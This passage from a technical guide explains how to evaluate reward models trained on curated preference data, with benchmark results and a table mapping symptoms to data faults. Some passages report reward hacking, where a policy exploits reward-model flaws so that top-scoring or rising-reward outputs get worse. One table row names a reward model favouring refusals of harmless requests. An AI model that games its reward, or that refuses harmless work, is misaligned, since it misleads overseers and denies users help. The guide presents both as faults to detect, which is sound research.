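A developer who wants to know whether curation helped should compare the curated data with a random subset of the same size. In the invented example, this means training one reward model on the 7,145 curated pairs and another on 7,145 pairs drawn at random from the original 10,000.

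This comparison combines two effects because the filters removed doubtful labels and also changed the mix. A second random subset with the same mix as the curated data (3,000 open-ended, 1,620 closed-ended, 1,805 reasoning and 720 safety pairs) can separate them. If the curated data beats the first subset but only matches the second, the benefit came from the new mix, and the developer could have gotten it without filtering. Training another model on all 10,000 pairs shows whether the filters removed more useful information than noise.

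One pass over 10,000 pairs is 40% more training than one pass over 7,145. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that training for more than one pass can improve a reward model, contrary to the usual advice. The full and curated data are therefore worth comparing at equal numbers of training steps as well as equal numbers of passes.

Detecting small differences requires repeated runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between random seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Averaging five runs of each model reduces this to 0.3 points. The choice of test pairs adds uncertainty that more seeds can't reduce. If two models rank 100 of 1,000 test pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 point. A gain of 0.1 points, like the one from language-model filtering in the Skywork project,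 would be well within this uncertainty.

The test labels should come from people, and the model that filtered the training data should have no part in selecting or labelling the test pairs. Suppose a reward model is right on 750 of 1,000 test pairs. The developer then runs the filter on the test set, and it removes 200 pairs, 150 of which the reward model got wrong. Accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%, although the reward model hasn't changed. Choosing the filter's threshold by test accuracy also inflates the score, though less, so the developer needs a separate validation set for choosing the threshold.

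### Accuracy by domain and by style

A reward model's average score can hide a weak domain that does a lot of damage in reinforcement learning. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared measures of reward models with the quality of the language models trained with them. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's scores in its weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit a weakness in any domain.

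The best reward model on Zhou and Li's benchmark was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3. It was right on 73% of chat and safety pairs, but only 68% of writing pairs and 66% of reasoning pairs.

RM-Bench should be reported by style too. Its easy pairs have a style that favours the right answer, its normal pairs have matching styles, and its hard pairs have a style that favours the wrong answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives these results:

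| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 20B | 72.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 72.2% | 47.8% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8B | 92.8% | 86.5% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The first two models have almost the same average, but style affects the second far more. A score below 50% on hard pairs means that style usually outweighs content. If curation raises the hard score and lowers the easy score about equally, as patterning did, the model probably hasn't become better at judging content. A higher score on the normal pairs is better evidence that its judgement has improved.

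### RewardBench 2 and its test for ties

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In the first five, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users.

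The ties domain contains questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether the reward model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model scores "red" 2.0, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 0.9. It ranks both correct answers above brown, but the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the spread of 0.8. In reinforcement learning, switching from green to red would therefore increase the reward more than correcting brown to green.

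This makes the ties domain a useful check on how the developer handled ties, since accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't measure whether a model arbitrarily prefers some good answers to others. In the results of Malik and colleagues, the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters had the best average, at 84.1%, but scored only 81.2% on ties. Several models with lower averages did better on ties, including one that scored 90.6%. The Skywork model's weakest domain was precise instruction-following, at 66.3%, though most other leading models scored below 55% on it. An experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels flipped reached an average of 86.5%. Newer models may have passed these scores, so a developer should check the current leaderboard before choosing a baseline.

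### Why a high RewardBench score says little

The original RewardBench is easier and has known flaws. It contains 2,985 pairs from 23 sources, and its creators built many of them semi-automatically. They acknowledged that the reasoning pairs may contain spurious correlations. For example, if correct and incorrect solutions come from different sources, a reward model can rank them by recognising the source. Frick and colleagues add that errors made by altering a good response or its prompt differ from the mistakes language models make by themselves.

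A reward model that scores high on RewardBench doesn't reliably score high on other benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4% on RewardBench and RM-Mistral-7B scored 80.9%, but RM-Mistral-7B averaged higher on the other six benchmarks, at 62.2% compared with 60.1%.

The choice of benchmark can change a conclusion about data. The Skywork developers trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and another on all of them combined. The best single dataset gave an average of 69.4% over seven benchmarks, while the combination gave 68.9%, which they present as a decline. Without RewardBench, the combination is slightly ahead, at 67.1% against 66.9%. Adding far more data therefore hardly improved the reward model on the newer benchmarks, but it didn't make it worse.

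### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling takes little compute and shows how a reward model behaves when responses are selected for high scores. For each prompt, the developer samples N responses from a language model, keeps the one with the highest score, and checks its quality another way, such as by comparing it with the correct answer or asking a human judge. Repeating this for N from 1 to 32 gives a curve of quality against N.

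The curve should rise, because more samples make it more likely that at least one is good. But they also raise the chance that a bad response gets a high score because of a flaw in the reward model. When Frick and colleagues drew these curves for a set of Python problems, many of them turned downward as N grew. A falling curve means that the responses with the highest scores are worse than those with somewhat lower scores, which an ordinary accuracy test can easily miss.

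Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2, and *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its pairs also selected better answers in code and mathematics.

Pairwise accuracy alone is harder to interpret. The best model on Zhou and Li's benchmark had 70% pairwise accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would pick the best of four responses only 34% of the time. It did so 49% of the time, so its errors must cluster on certain prompts.

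### Training a language model

The final test is to train a language model against the reward model. Frick and colleagues did this indirectly for nine leading reward models, using DPO. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of the nine datasets and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

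Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error. The ranking on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ranking by users. But all nine reward models were chosen partly for doing well on RewardBench, and correlations are unreliable over such a narrow range of scores, so this result doesn't mean that a high score is harmful.

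The Skywork developers found a similar problem when they used reinforcement learning. The last two columns show average scores on four sets of chat requests. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama model scored 33.2 and the Qwen model 40.0.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama, 8B | 93.1% | 71.8% | 64.7% | 31.6 | 45.9 |
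| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Gemma, 27B | 94.3% | 75.3% | 67.6% | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 4B | 93.4% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 92.8% | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The first three reward models are within 1.2 points of one another on RewardBench, yet one of them made the Llama model worse and another improved it by 5 points. The two newer benchmarks put all four in the right order. Four reward models from one developer are too few to show that this holds generally.

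Newer benchmarks can fail as well. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write a judgement before giving a verdict. They scored similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. A language model trained with one kept improving, while the same model trained with the other collapsed even as its reward rose steadily.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theory of why this happens. In the simplest case they analyse, the push that reinforcement learning gives to a response y is

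π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

where π(y) is the probability that the language model writes y. Suppose the average reward is 0.4. A mediocre response with a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 40% gets a push of 0.08. An excellent response with a reward of 1 and a probability of 1% gets only 0.006, so training at first concentrates on the mediocre one. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would actually speed up progress. An error on a response that the language model almost never writes would hardly matter. Ordinary accuracy counts both errors equally.

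In their experiments, accuracy on the training prompts predicted the gains from reinforcement learning much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was negatively correlated with those gains. Malik and colleagues also found that results can suffer badly when the reward model and the language model come from different model families. The most informative test pairs are therefore responses that the language model to be trained gives to its training prompts, with labels from people. If a full training run is too expensive, accuracy on these pairs and a best-of-N curve are the best substitutes.

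### From symptoms to data faults

Test results can also help a developer find out what is wrong with the data. Most symptoms have several possible causes, including some outside the data, so the table lists only what to check first.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the data | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss falls to almost zero within one source | A leak, or pairs that are too easy | Predict the label from words alone, without the prompt |
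| RM-Bench scores are high on easy pairs and low on hard ones | Chosen responses are longer or more heavily formatted | Count features by source, before and after each filter |
| The model prefers refusals to harmless requests | Too few pairs in which answering is right | Count both kinds of safety pair after filtering |
| One domain is weak although it started with many pairs | A filter removed most of its useful pairs, or annotators judged something else | Recount the domain and read the annotation instructions |
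| Accuracy is good but the ties score is low | Near-ties carry certain labels | Relabel a sample of close pairs and allow ties |
| Margins are small in every domain | Random label errors or too much smoothing | Have people relabel a random sample |
| Margins are very large on questions that divide people | Filters removed the minority's labels | Compare margins with the original votes |
| A judge that reads both responses changes its verdict when they swap places | Order imbalance | Count how often the first response wins |
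| Curated data does no better than a random subset with the same mix | The filter removes good and bad labels alike | Have people check flagged and unflagged pairs |
| Accuracy improves only on test pairs that passed the filter | The filter and the test set share a bias | Test on human labels that the filter never touched |
| The best-of-N curve falls as N grows | The labels reward a feature that people don't value | Read the highest-scoring responses and look for what they share |
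| Benchmark scores rise but the trained language model gets worse | The pairs don't resemble the language model's own responses | Label pairs sampled from that model |
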